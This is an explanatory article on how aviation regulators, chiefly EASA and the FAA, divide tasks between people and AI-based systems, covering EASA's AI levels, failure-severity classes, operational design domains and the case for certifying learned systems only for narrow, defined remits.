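# Dividing functions between humans and AI in aviation: narrow remits and all-encompassing systems

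## Functions, authority and limits in aviation automation

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job people should do and which parts machines should do. In aviation, it covers the work of pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. Most of its history concerns conventional automation, but the question has come up again because manufacturers now propose components that rely on machine learning (ML), where a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules an engineer wrote. Regulators assess such a system by the work it does, what it may do without human approval, and the conditions in which it may operate.

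An autopilot that holds altitude is about the simplest case. The pilot selects 10,000 feet and engages the mode. The autopilot then compares the measured altitude with the selected one many times a second and moves the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, to correct any difference. It does not choose the altitude, talk to air traffic control or watch for other aircraft. The pilot can disconnect it at any time.

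Holding altitude is a *function*, a defined piece of work that a person or a machine can perform. Pilots did it by hand before autopilots existed, and they still can. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a human factors standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses *task* for something smaller, a discrete and complete activity, such as setting the thrust, that contributes to a larger piece of work. This definition comes from Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which gives manufacturers guidance ahead of binding rules. A task can pass from pilot to machine and back, but only one of them has it at a time.

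*Authority* is the power to decide or act without someone's prior approval. The autopilot has authority over the elevator while the mode is on, but not over the choice of altitude. People in the field use *responsibility* in two senses. The first is a duty to perform a task. In one of EASA's examples, an AI-based system (one with at least one part that uses machine learning or automated reasoning over a knowledge base) takes responsibility for speed during a descent, while the pilot takes responsibility for the aircraft's attitude and trim. The second sense is having to answer for the outcome, which EASA leaves with people at every level of AI that Issue 02 covers.

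A system's *remit* consists of its functions, its authority, the conditions in which it may act and how long it may act for. Regulators do not use the word, but they ask for most of this information. EASA expects an applicant to write a concept of operations, which describes the system from the user's point of view and states who performs which tasks, in what scenarios and within what operating limits.

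### Wide and narrow remits

A remit can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. EASA describes an AI-based system that manages altitude. For that purpose, it can move the horizontal surfaces, extend the flaps, set a reference altitude and change the thrust, but it cannot access anything else on the aircraft. Its range of functions is considerably wider than that of the altitude hold, which controls only the elevator.

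Authority varies independently of function. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS X, an airborne collision-avoidance system, as generating advisories that pilots follow to avert a collision. A system that also flew the manoeuvre would need much wider authority, though it might compute the manoeuvre in exactly the same way.

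Conditions are the weather, places, speeds and aircraft states in which the system may work. A landing aid might be approved only for surveyed runways in clear daylight, or for any runway in any weather. Duration is how long the system acts, and it varies separately from authority. Some fighter aircraft carry a system that takes the controls without the pilot's approval when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This is about as much authority as a machine can have, but the system returns the controls within seconds. An altitude hold has very little authority but may run for ten hours. Duration can also differ between tasks. EASA's altitude manager might handle only speed during cruise, but flaps, ailerons, thrust and attitude during the initial climb.

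A *narrow system* has a remit that its designers fix in advance: its functions, its degree of authority, the conditions in which it operates, and the points at which it starts and stops. An *all-encompassing system* is designed for a whole operation, or for whatever task arises, without a closed list of functions and conditions. Its authority and duration tend to be open too, because nobody can say beforehand what an unlisted task will require or how long it will take.

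Most proposals lie somewhere between these poles. A system that flew cargo by itself between two airports, with its route, weather conditions and functions all listed, would have a very wide remit, but an examiner could still read all of it. EASA makes a similar distinction. It reserves *autonomy* for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control, and uses *advanced automation* for one that runs without human intervention under specified conditions. It calls even the highest of its AI levels advanced automation.

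A narrow remit is also different from a narrow technical ability. A system's remit is what its designers, its operator and the regulator permit it to do, which may be less or more than it is able to do. A general-purpose language model might have the sole job of suggesting the next radio frequency. Its ability is then much wider than its remit, so something other than its own limitations has to keep it within that remit. A remit can also exceed a system's ability. A basic altitude hold has no information about terrain and will hold 6,000 feet towards an 8,000-foot ridge. If an operator permits its use among mountains, the crew must keep the aircraft clear of terrain.

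### From the Fitts list to four stages

Research on how to divide the work began with Paul Fitts's *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (1951), a report for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Fitts, a psychologist, edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues. They wanted a general answer to how people and machines should share work in future air traffic control, and in the process they drew up eleven statements about what each did better than the other.

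*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list's eleven statements, six of which favour people. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive and routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list assigns holding altitude to the autopilot, because the work is routine and needs quick, smooth corrections, and leaves the pilot to judge whether 10,000 feet is still a sensible altitude.

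Fitts and his colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines", and added that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. Several entries in their list are now out of date, most obviously the one on inductive reasoning, since machine learning is a form of it. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which functions engineers tend to automate, but do not recommend it as a design procedure. Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading", and many others have criticised it since.

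The list has one feature that makes it awkward even for the autopilot: each function goes to one side or the other. Yet elsewhere in the same report Fitts and his colleagues distinguished four arrangements for air traffic control, running from fully automatic control, through automatic control with a human monitor and semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, to control by people with good displays and data. Half a century later Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) worked out a finer version of that idea. They split the handling of a function into four stages that correspond to stages in human information processing, and proposed that designers could automate each stage to its own degree, from low to high:

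- *Information acquisition*: sensing the world and registering the data.
- *Information analysis*: working out what the data imply, including what will happen next.
- *Decision and action selection*: choosing among the options.
- *Action implementation*: carrying out the choice.

In the altitude hold, acquisition is almost entirely automatic. A sensor measures the outside air pressure and the system converts it to an altitude, although on many aircraft the crew must still enter the local pressure setting that makes the reading correct. The autopilot also does the analysis, calculating how far the aircraft is from the selected altitude and how fast that difference is changing. Decisions are shared at the third stage, where the pilot selects the altitude, usually on a controller's instruction, and the autopilot selects each small correction to the nose. At the action stage, the autopilot moves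 the elevator, but the pilot may still control the thrust.

So the model can classify automation clearly only once the function is specified. For the same equipment, "keep the aircraft at 10,000 feet" is highly automated at all four stages, while "choose a safe altitude" is almost manual. The stages also distinguish systems that a single overall score would group together. ACAS X automates much of the first three stages and leaves the fourth to the pilots, while a remotely controlled actuator does the reverse. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought the choice of stage and degree mattered because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine. EASA based its own AI levels on the four stages.

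### How severe a failure could be

The stages describe who does what, but they don't measure how much harm follows if the machine does its part badly, which matters more to a regulator. Aviation regulators address this by classifying *failure conditions*, the effects on the aircraft and the people aboard when a function stops or goes wrong. One device can have several. If the altitude hold disconnects in cruise and sounds a warning, the pilots take over with little consequence. If it drifts off altitude without a warning in busy airspace, the danger is greater. If it commands a hard nose-down movement close to the ground, it could kill everyone aboard.

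In a Federal Register rule (2024), the FAA describes the system safety assessment as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements. According to the training firm Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a "catastrophic" failure used to mean one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing and now means one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane; regulators also split the old "major" severity class in two. Bentley (2024), a trainer at the same firm, gives EASA's description of a minor failure as one that calls only for crew actions well within the crew's capabilities.

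| Failure condition | Typical effect | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No loss of operational capability, no added workload | E |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins; the crew cope easily | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or significant extra workload | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; the crew may be too stretched to perform reliably; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B |
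| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | A |

The more severe a failure condition's effect, the rarer the condition has to be. For a catastrophic condition, the usual target is an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to log a billion hours. The target applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly on target, would have a combined probability of catastrophic failure of about one in ten million per flight hour.

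No manufacturer can demonstrate a rate like that by flying, so engineers argue for it from the design. Suppose an aircraft has two altitude channels, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion. A single design error present in both channels would invalidate this calculation, because the failures would no longer be independent. For reasons like this, regulators have treated the numbers with some caution. In a 1988 circular, since superseded, the FAA presented them as support for experienced engineering judgement and a supplement to qualitative analysis and tests. Its current circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still makes engineering and operational judgement the basis of any showing of compliance.

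Software is hard to fit into these calculations. A sensor wears out at a measurable rate, but a program with an error fails whenever it receives the input that triggers the error. EASA notes that safety analysts do not normally put a figure on software reliability. They rely instead on *development assurance*, which is planned and documented work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the worst failure to which an item could contribute determines its *development assurance level*, from E to A in the table, and the level determines how much evidence the developer must provide. At level A, for instance, software tests must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own. Werner and colleagues list the main standards for this process: ARP4754 for developing the system, ARP4761 for assessing its safety, DO-178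 for software and DO-254 for hardware.

EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it would at first accept supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components that contain no level A or B items. It would initially accept unsupervised learning, which works without labels, only at level D. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give an item a lower level when independent items back it up, but EASA does not allow such reductions inside ML components for now. In effect, this keeps learned components out of functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, whatever the model's size or test scores.

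The severity of a failure depends on the system's remit as well as its technology. A wrong altitude is less dangerous on a display that the crew can check against another instrument than in a system that uses it to move the elevator near the ground. Failures in a system that only advises can also be severe. One of EASA's use cases helps maintenance inspectors find damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images. The inspector makes the final decision, so the system has little authority. But many such inspections exist to catch a crack before it grows to a dangerous size, and EASA points to the risk that inspectors who trust the system will look less carefully at an image it has passed as clean.

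### The conditions of use

Severity classes and claims that a system works both depend on the operating conditions. EASA uses the term *operational domain* (OD) for the conditions under which designers intend the AI-based system as a whole to function. These include geography, weather and the state of the aircraft, and cover abnormal and emergency conditions as well as routine ones. Limits may depend on one another. For example, the maximum acceptable crosswind for an automatic landing might be lower on a wet runway than on a dry one. EASA expects the OD to record such links.

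Engineers have long written down operating conditions for aircraft equipment, though less formally. Machine learning requires a further, more detailed description because a learned component's behaviour depends on its training data. EASA's *operational design domain* (ODD) applies to the AI/ML constituent, the hardware and software package that contains the learned model and the conventional processing around it. For each operating parameter, the ODD gives a range and a distribution, meaning how often different values occur. Where an OD might specify daylight, the ODD for a camera-based component would have to specify which sun angles count as daylight and how common each one is, since a model trained almost entirely on noon images may do poorly at dusk even though both are within the range. Developers then use the ODD to select training data, check whether the data are complete and representative,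 and monitor inputs in service.

An ODD can be incomplete. EASA uses the term *novelty* for data that lie within every stated range but would have fallen outside the ODD if the developers had included one more parameter. Checking data against the listed ranges will not detect such cases, so the choice of parameters matters as much as the limits on each.

The terms are easy to confuse with the car industry's. Werner and colleagues point out that carmakers use "operational design domain" (ODD) for the operating conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the OD. If a self-driving car may operate only on certain motorways in dry weather, those conditions are its ODD to carmakers but its OD in EASA's terms. Under EASA's usage, the car's vision component would need its own ODD, with the ranges and distributions of the images it receives.

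## EASA's levels of AI and the predefined division of tasks

EASA's AI levels, from 0 to 3B, describe who makes the decisions, which is a separate question from the conditions in which a system may operate. The scale combines the four stages of Parasuraman and his colleagues with a measure of how much authority the *end user* keeps. The end user is the pilot, controller or other person who works with the system in operation.

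In Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA described three main levels of AI, beginning with assistance at Level 1. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four, adding Level 0 for AI that acquires and analyses information without direct contact with an end user or any link to a decision.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Example |
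|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | No decision involved | System processes information only | No end user interacts with it | Background processing of sensor data |
| 1A: augmentation | End user | End user | End user, who keeps full authority | Predicted climb rate on a controller's display |
| 1B: assistance | End user, with options from the system | End user | End user, who keeps full authority | Radio frequency suggestion |
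| 2A: cooperation | End user, or system under the user's direction | System | End user, for every decision and action | Automatic landing that continues or goes around at decision height |
| 2B: collaboration | End user and system | End user and system | End user, for every action | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | System | System | End user, after an alert, when safety or security requires it | Drone fleet with one supervising operator |
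| 3B: non-supervised automation | System | System | Nobody | Drone flight with no person involved in the operation |

The examples for Levels 1B to 3A come from Issue 02. The other three are illustrations that fit EASA's definitions.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than the table suggests. EASA writes in its overview that the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but in a later note it allows a Level 1 system to act automatically and adds that this does not affect the level. If a pilot accepts a suggested frequency and the radio then tunes itself, the system has only supported the decision, which points to Level 1B. Yet EASA also places a system that automatically carries out a course of action chosen by the end user in Level 2A. It tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so the cautious classification is 2A.

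### The questions that separate the levels

An examiner can place a system by working up from the bottom of the scale:

- *Does an end user interact with the AI directly?* This separates Level 0 from Level 1. A program that cleans up sensor data for another computer has no end user. If it presents its results to a pilot, it moves to Level 1, even though the pilot makes the same decisions as before.
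- *Does it help the end user choose an action?* A prediction that another aircraft will climb through 8,000 feet adds to what the controller knows, so it is Level 1A. A list of headings that would keep the two aircraft apart is Level 1B. Two options are enough for 1B, such as accepting a suggested frequency or amending it.
- *Does the system select or carry out actions itself?* If so, it is at least Level 2A, subject to the difficulty with the radio.
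- *Can the system take over some of the decision-making and change the division of tasks during the work?* These abilities, together with a shared picture of the situation, separate Level 2B from 2A.
- *Can the end user intervene in every decision or action?* EASA calls this a strong prerequisite for Level 2. At Level 3A the end user can override the system only in selected cases, to keep the operation safe or secure.
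- *Does the operation have an end user at all?* If not, the system is Level 3B.

EASA also names four degrees of human control over automatic decisions and actions: *directed* at Level 2A, *supervised* at 2B, *safeguarded* at 3A and *non-supervised* at 3B. At Level 2A, the end user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the end user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions in what EASA calls "relative independence".

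EASA says the end user has full authority at Level 2A, but in its landing example the system itself decides at the decision height whether to continue. The pilot keeps full authority in the sense that they can check that decision and go around even if the system continues. At a decision height of 200 feet, an airliner descending at three degrees and 140 knots is about 16 seconds from touchdown. The pilot's authority therefore depends on noticing a bad decision within that time.

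EASA assigns the level to the *high-level task*, which it defines as a cluster of tasks at the highest level of interaction between the person and the system. It warns applicants against splitting the system into small functions when they classify it. An automatic landing system corrects the flight path without the pilot approving each correction, so classifying the corrections alone would suggest unsupervised automation. But the pilot interacts with the system at the level of landing the aircraft, and oversees that task.

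A system that qualifies for several levels is assigned the highest. One that suggests frequencies and also lands the aircraft is Level 2A even on flights where the crew land by hand. The level is static because it reflects the most the system can do. A manufacturer could therefore lower it by removing a single capability, and so has some incentive to keep the remit narrow.

EASA contrasts its scale with automation schemes in which the level can change during an operation. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, envisages automation that works by itself within a predefined scope and hands the work back to the controller outside it. The controller's share of the work therefore varies with the traffic. An AI-based system built this way would have one EASA level for the whole operation. If controllers could not intervene in each decision while traffic stayed within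 the scope, that level would presumably be 3A. The arrangement also needs a reliable way to detect when a situation has left the scope, and the AI level does not measure how reliable that detection is.

The level also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. A survey drone over empty sea might operate at Level 3A with little danger to anyone, while the Level 1 aid for maintenance inspectors could contribute to a missed crack. EASA decides which of its objectives apply to a project based on both the AI level and the assurance level, which reflects the severity of failure.

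### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA's scheme bears most directly on the division of work at Level 2, where both the person and the machine may act. In *cooperation*, at Level 2A, the system helps end users accomplish their own goals. It follows a predefined *task allocation pattern*, which specifies who holds which tasks, and reports back on its decisions and actions. EASA calls this a directive approach. The system and the end user do not need a shared understanding of the situation, and communication between them is less important than at Level 2B.

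In *collaboration*, at Level 2B, the end user and the system pursue a shared goal and work out together how to reach it. This requires good communication, because they have to exchange information about the situation and be able to change both their strategy and their division of tasks in real time. EASA uses the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but explains that a machine has only a representation of the situation. A Level 2B system can renegotiate its tasks but not the shared goal, which is predefined, so it is not autonomous in EASA's sense.

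EASA distinguishes the *allocation scheme*, which is the full set of tasks that the end user or the system could hold, from the *allocation pattern*, which is the set that the system holds at a particular time. For the altitude manager described earlier, the scheme covers everything it may control, while its pattern in cruise may contain only speed. Both Level 2A and Level 2B have a fixed scheme, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B.

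A predefined division of tasks can vary during a flight. The altitude manager can do more during the initial climb than in cruise and still be Level 2A, provided its designers specified both patterns in advance. At Level 2A, however, it cannot agree a different division with the pilot halfway through the climb. This limits its remit, because the designers have to decide beforehand which divisions of work the aircraft will ever use.

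Suppose a scheme contains eight tasks, and each can go to either the pilot or the system. EASA does not allow both to hold the same task at once, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible divisions. A Level 2A designer who specifies one division for each of five phases of flight has five to describe and test. At Level 2B, the pilot and the system could reach any of the 256, with 65,280 possible changes from one division to another (256 × 255). A sensible designer would rule out many of these, for instance by keeping the throttles and airbrakes together, but too many would remain to treat individually. The designer would therefore have to specify rules for changing the division and show that the rules work.

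The predefined division of tasks at Level 2A may suit an unanticipated emergency badly, whereas at Level 2B the pilot could reassign tasks. However, a Level 2B system must keep track of what the pilot is doing, correctly interpret requests to change the division, and confirm who now holds each task. A misunderstanding could leave neither the pilot nor the system controlling speed. At Level 2A the pilot can learn the division beforehand, but may still forget it under pressure.

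### The documentation that CO-04 requires

Under Objective CO-04, EASA asks applicants to define and document the concept of operations, including the task allocation pattern between the end users and the system. Applicants should also focus on the operational domain (OD) and on specific operational limitations and assumptions.

The document draws on two earlier objectives. Under CO-01, the applicant lists the end users, their roles and responsibilities, the expertise they should have, and whether they will cooperate or collaborate with the system. Under CO-02, the applicant identifies the goals and high-level tasks for each end user. For CO-04, the applicant then divides the high-level tasks into as many smaller tasks as necessary and explains how people will interact with the system.

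The applicant also writes operational scenarios from the end user's point of view. EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event in a given environment and aims to fulfil a task. The scenarios must cover both normal operation and degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected. Without the degraded modes, a document could assign a task to the machine and leave open who would do it after a failure.

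The division of tasks and the operational domain depend on each other. For example, an automatic landing system might be allowed to operate only when the crosswind is below 20 knots. This limit is of little use unless somebody is assigned to check the wind and the crew know what they must take over if it rises to 25 knots during the approach. Conversely, saying that the system controls the flight path is incomplete without the wind limit. The same document also guides the collection of training and test data.

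CO-04 fits Level 2A better than Level 2B. The objective calls for the allocation *pattern*, while the accompanying guidance calls for the allocation *scheme*. A Level 2A applicant can supply both in full, whereas a Level 2B applicant can supply the scheme and the rules for changing the division, but listing every division in advance would make the system Level 2A.

Under objective CO-05, the applicant records how end users contributed to the development, and EASA expects their representatives to take part from planning through to approval. Under objective CO-06, the applicant breaks the system's functions down to the lowest level and assigns each to a subsystem or component. The design and safety assessment therefore cover the small functions, even though the applicant must not use them one by one to set the AI level.

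### Automatic taxiing and a virtual co-pilot

One use case in Issue 02 is an automatic taxi system, which EASA examined with Boeing under an innovation partnership contract. Taxiing is a convenient example because crews already treat it as a series of distinct steps. The table illustrates a simplified division of tasks for such a system and is not Boeing's specification.

| Task | Who holds it | What the other party does |
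|---|---|---|
| Obtain the taxi clearance and read it back | Crew | None |
| Enter and confirm the cleared route | Crew | System displays the route |
| Track the aircraft's position | System | Crew compare it with the chart and the view outside |
| Steer along the taxiway | System | Crew can take over the steering |
| Control the speed | System | Crew can brake |
| Stop for an obstacle | System | Crew can stop the aircraft sooner |
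| Decide to cross a runway after clearance | Crew | System waits at the line for a command |
| Enter the runway for take-off | Crew | System is off |

Under EASA's rules, this system would be Level 2A. It moves the aircraft, so it does more than support a decision. The designers have fixed who does each task, and the crew can monitor the system and intervene throughout. The crew choose the route and direct the high-level task of taxiing to the runway, though they do not approve individual steering corrections.

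Small changes to the arrangement would alter the level, even if the camera and the learned model that interprets its images stayed the same. If the system only displayed the aircraft's position while the pilots steered, it would be Level 1A. If it also proposed two ways around a closed taxiway, it would be 1B. If it could agree with the captain, on the spot, to take over a task the captain normally performed, it would be a candidate for 2B, provided it also shared a goal and a picture of the situation with the crew. If the cockpit were empty and a remote operator intervened only after an alert, it would be 3A.

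The documentation for CO-04 would need more detail than the table, including the airports, visibility and surface conditions in which the system may taxi, and perhaps a lower speed limit on wet pavement. It would also have to specify what happens when, for example, snow covers the centreline or dirt obscures the camera. Having the system stop and the crew resume steering would be adequate on a quiet taxiway, but less so with another aircraft close behind or the tail still over an active runway.

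Issue 02 also has a "virtual use case", Proxima, on teaming between a pilot and AI. In its guidance on the levels, EASA describes this kind of virtual co-pilot as working in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The co-pilot shares tasks and goals with the pilot, and the two can use natural language to readjust their strategies and decisions.

In EASA's descent example, the pilot and the system share the goal of managing the flight profile. The system controls speed, and the pilot controls attitude and trim. If a warning light comes on and the pilot wants both hands free for a checklist, the pilot can ask the virtual co-pilot to control attitude as well. The virtual co-pilot confirms, and the pilot takes the task back afterwards. The designers had to include attitude control in the scheme, but they did not have to anticipate this particular exchange.

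The virtual co-pilot is at Level 2B because the division of tasks can change, it shares a goal and a picture of the situation with the pilot, and it has partial authority to decide. Using ordinary speech is not enough to reach that level, since a system that responded to spoken commands but always kept to a predefined division of tasks would remain at Level 2A. Speech matters at Level 2B because the pilot and the system need a quick way to establish what each is doing.

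The upper boundary depends on whether the pilot can intervene in every action. If the airline let the only pilot on the flight deck sleep during cruise, with an alarm to wake them, the pilot could not intervene in every action, and the virtual co-pilot would meet the description of Level 3A for that period. Since a system is classified at the highest level it meets, one hour of sleep in a ten-hour flight would apparently make the whole system Level 3A, even if the pilot and the virtual co-pilot shared the work for the other nine.

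### How Level 3 has changed

EASA's definitions above Level 2 have been less settled. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), its plan for AI in aviation, split Level 3 in two. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, a person at Level 3A supervised the system and could override it when safety or security required, while at Level 3B the person was out of the loop and could not. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's senior software expert, told the magazine that full human oversight of the design phase was nevertheless mandatory.

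Issue 02 kept a form of override at Level 3A but distinguished 3A from 3B by whether an end user is present. EASA described this as provisional and gave no detailed guidance for Level 3 until it published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) describes Level 3 as opening the way to operations in which the end user may be "either remotely present, or not present". The proposal includes ways to oversee these operations, such as an independent technical system that would stand in for an absent person.

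The change can affect how a system is classified. A system that takes control to avoid terrain and locks out the pilot until the danger has passed would have been 3B under the split by override, because the pilot could not stop it. Its level is less obvious under the split by presence, since the pilot is in the cockpit. The split by presence does have a practical advantage for an examiner, who can quite easily establish whether an operation includes a person. It is harder to establish whether that person could intervene effectively, and a remote operator with a slow data link might offer little more protection than no operator at all.

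Level 3 also calls into question the rule that people answer for the outcome. EASA considers accountability unaffected at Levels 1 and 2, but wrote in Issue 02 that giving a system full authority would require separate consideration. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still says that authorities should ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

### Narrow AI and the state of the rules

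Proposed Issue 03 covers more techniques as well as more authority. EASA has added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a published summary of the paper's opening chapters, EASA still limits the scope to artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. The summary quotes EASA's statement that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

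EASA therefore treats the breadth of a system's job separately from its authority. A Level 3B system can fall within the scope of Issue 03 with no person involved, if it has a specific job in defined conditions. An all-encompassing adviser would have difficulty meeting that description even if a pilot made every decision. The levels are a poor guide to whether a remit is narrow, because they grade authority and interaction but not the number of functions or the range of conditions. Broad technical ability does not necessarily exclude a system from that scope, since *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that large language models are within it. The word "presently" also leaves EASA free to reconsider.

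The concept papers are not binding. EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as a first usable set and warns that the information in it does not guarantee final approval. EASA may still refer to the guidance in the documents it uses for an individual certification. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design that the general rules do not cover.

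Binding requirements will come through aviation law and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Little of the Act applies directly to civil aviation, and it relies on sectoral legislation to incorporate its requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation for this purpose. Following an amendment to the Act this year, its obligations for high-risk AI used as a safety component in products under sectoral law apply from 2 August 2028.

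EASA's first formal step was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft it published for comment on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2), which cover matters such as risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the proposal prepares the industry for requirements on Level 1 assistance and human-AI teaming, and that the group behind it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

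The proposal is generic, so an airline or air traffic control provider cannot learn from it alone how its own rules will change. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. The rules EASA lists for amendment include those on aircrew, air traffic controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes.

EASA opened the first proposal for comment for three months, and Halldale reported that the consultation would close in February 2026. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, whose latest entry dates from 28 April 2026, lists no second proposal on AI. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the agency was moving toward domain-specific requirements. The consultation on Issue 03 closed on 12 August, but EASA still described Issue 03 as proposed in its September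 conference paper.

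## The case for a narrow remit

EASA and the FAA both want AI to enter aviation through limited jobs in known conditions. Neither agency has published its reasoning as a single argument, but their guidance contains the parts of one. It has five premises:

1. For the worst failures, the safety target is too strict to prove by testing alone.
2. Engineers cannot trace a learned component's behaviour line by line to its requirements.
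3. A declared set of operating conditions can stand in for that tracing only if the developer has data that cover it.
4. Limits on a system's authority cap the harm its errors can do.
5. A person or a simpler system can take over in time only if the developer knows where the AI stops being reliable.

The conclusion is that regulators should approve a learned system for specified functions and conditions, with limited authority, and widen its remit only as evidence accumulates. Some of the premises support only part of that conclusion.

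### What testing can prove

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T = (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly that many hours. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example would take 1,000 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation assumes that the test flights resemble ordinary service and that nobody changes the software. After a software correction, the earlier hours count only if engineers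 can show that the change did no harm elsewhere.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing cannot feasibly confirm the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of errors during debugging, still require far too much testing. Running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs does not solve the problem either, because the reliability calculation depends on the programs failing independently, which experiments cannot confirm at such low failure rates.

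Simulation would be faster. Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the result would be only as accurate as the simulated world, and the failures that remain at one in a billion are likely to involve situations nobody thought to simulate.

All of this also applies to conventional software, for which regulators already rely on development assurance, so the first premise alone doesn't justify treating a learned component differently. It does support starting with functions whose failure does little damage. If one failure in 100,000 hours were tolerable, 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough to demonstrate that rate, and 100 aircraft could fly those hours in a year.

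### The broken link to requirements

Development assurance relies on being able to explain why each line of code is there. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, derive what each system must do, and continue down to individual lines of code. A reviewer can then trace any line back to the requirement it serves.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, says that "those links are broken" when developers train a component. A neural network may contain thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a reviewer asks why one of them is 0.37, the only answer is that training produced that value. The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to list the ways such a component could fail, because its abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". That undermines failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work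 through each possible failure and its consequences.

The FAA's earlier *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress required in a 2018 law, found that existing assurance practices did not address data-driven learning. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that strict safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, whose rules an engineer can read. Those applicants changed the technology and could, in principle, have kept the remit they wanted.

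Traceability has limits even in conventional software, because code can correctly implement a mistaken requirement. Its loss also matters less for some learned components. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X looks up its advisories in precalculated data. These data are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware, as Werner and colleagues explain, so researchers have trained neural networks to compress them. Engineers can compare a network's answers with the original entries, and a hybrid design called Safety Net preserves the correct answer where compression would lose it. Engineers have no such reference for a system that finds runways in camera images, because nobody can list the right answer for every possible image. The second premise is therefore strongest for functions that people can perform but cannot fully specify.

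### Covering the declared conditions

Reviewers who cannot follow how a component reaches its answers can still examine how it behaves across the conditions in which it will work. EASA therefore puts much weight on the operational design domain (ODD), which defines those conditions. EASA suggests that one way to check the data against the ODD is to divide the domain into boxes, with one dimension for each operating parameter, and count the data points in each box.

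Suppose a runway camera has to work across five parameters: height, distance from the runway, sun angle, visibility and crosswind. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. Collecting a million images, an average of ten per combination, would be manageable. Seven more parameters, such as runway width, surface wetness and dirt on the lens, also with ten intervals each, would raise the total to 10¹², or a trillion, combinations. At one image a second, collecting a single example of each would take about 32,000 years.

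Even with five parameters, the average is misleading. If the rarest interval of each parameter accounts for 1% of images, and the parameters are independent, all five rare values will occur together in one image in ten billion. Developers have to look for such cases deliberately or create them. EASA permits synthetic data and altered copies of real images, though it prefers test data collected from the real world.

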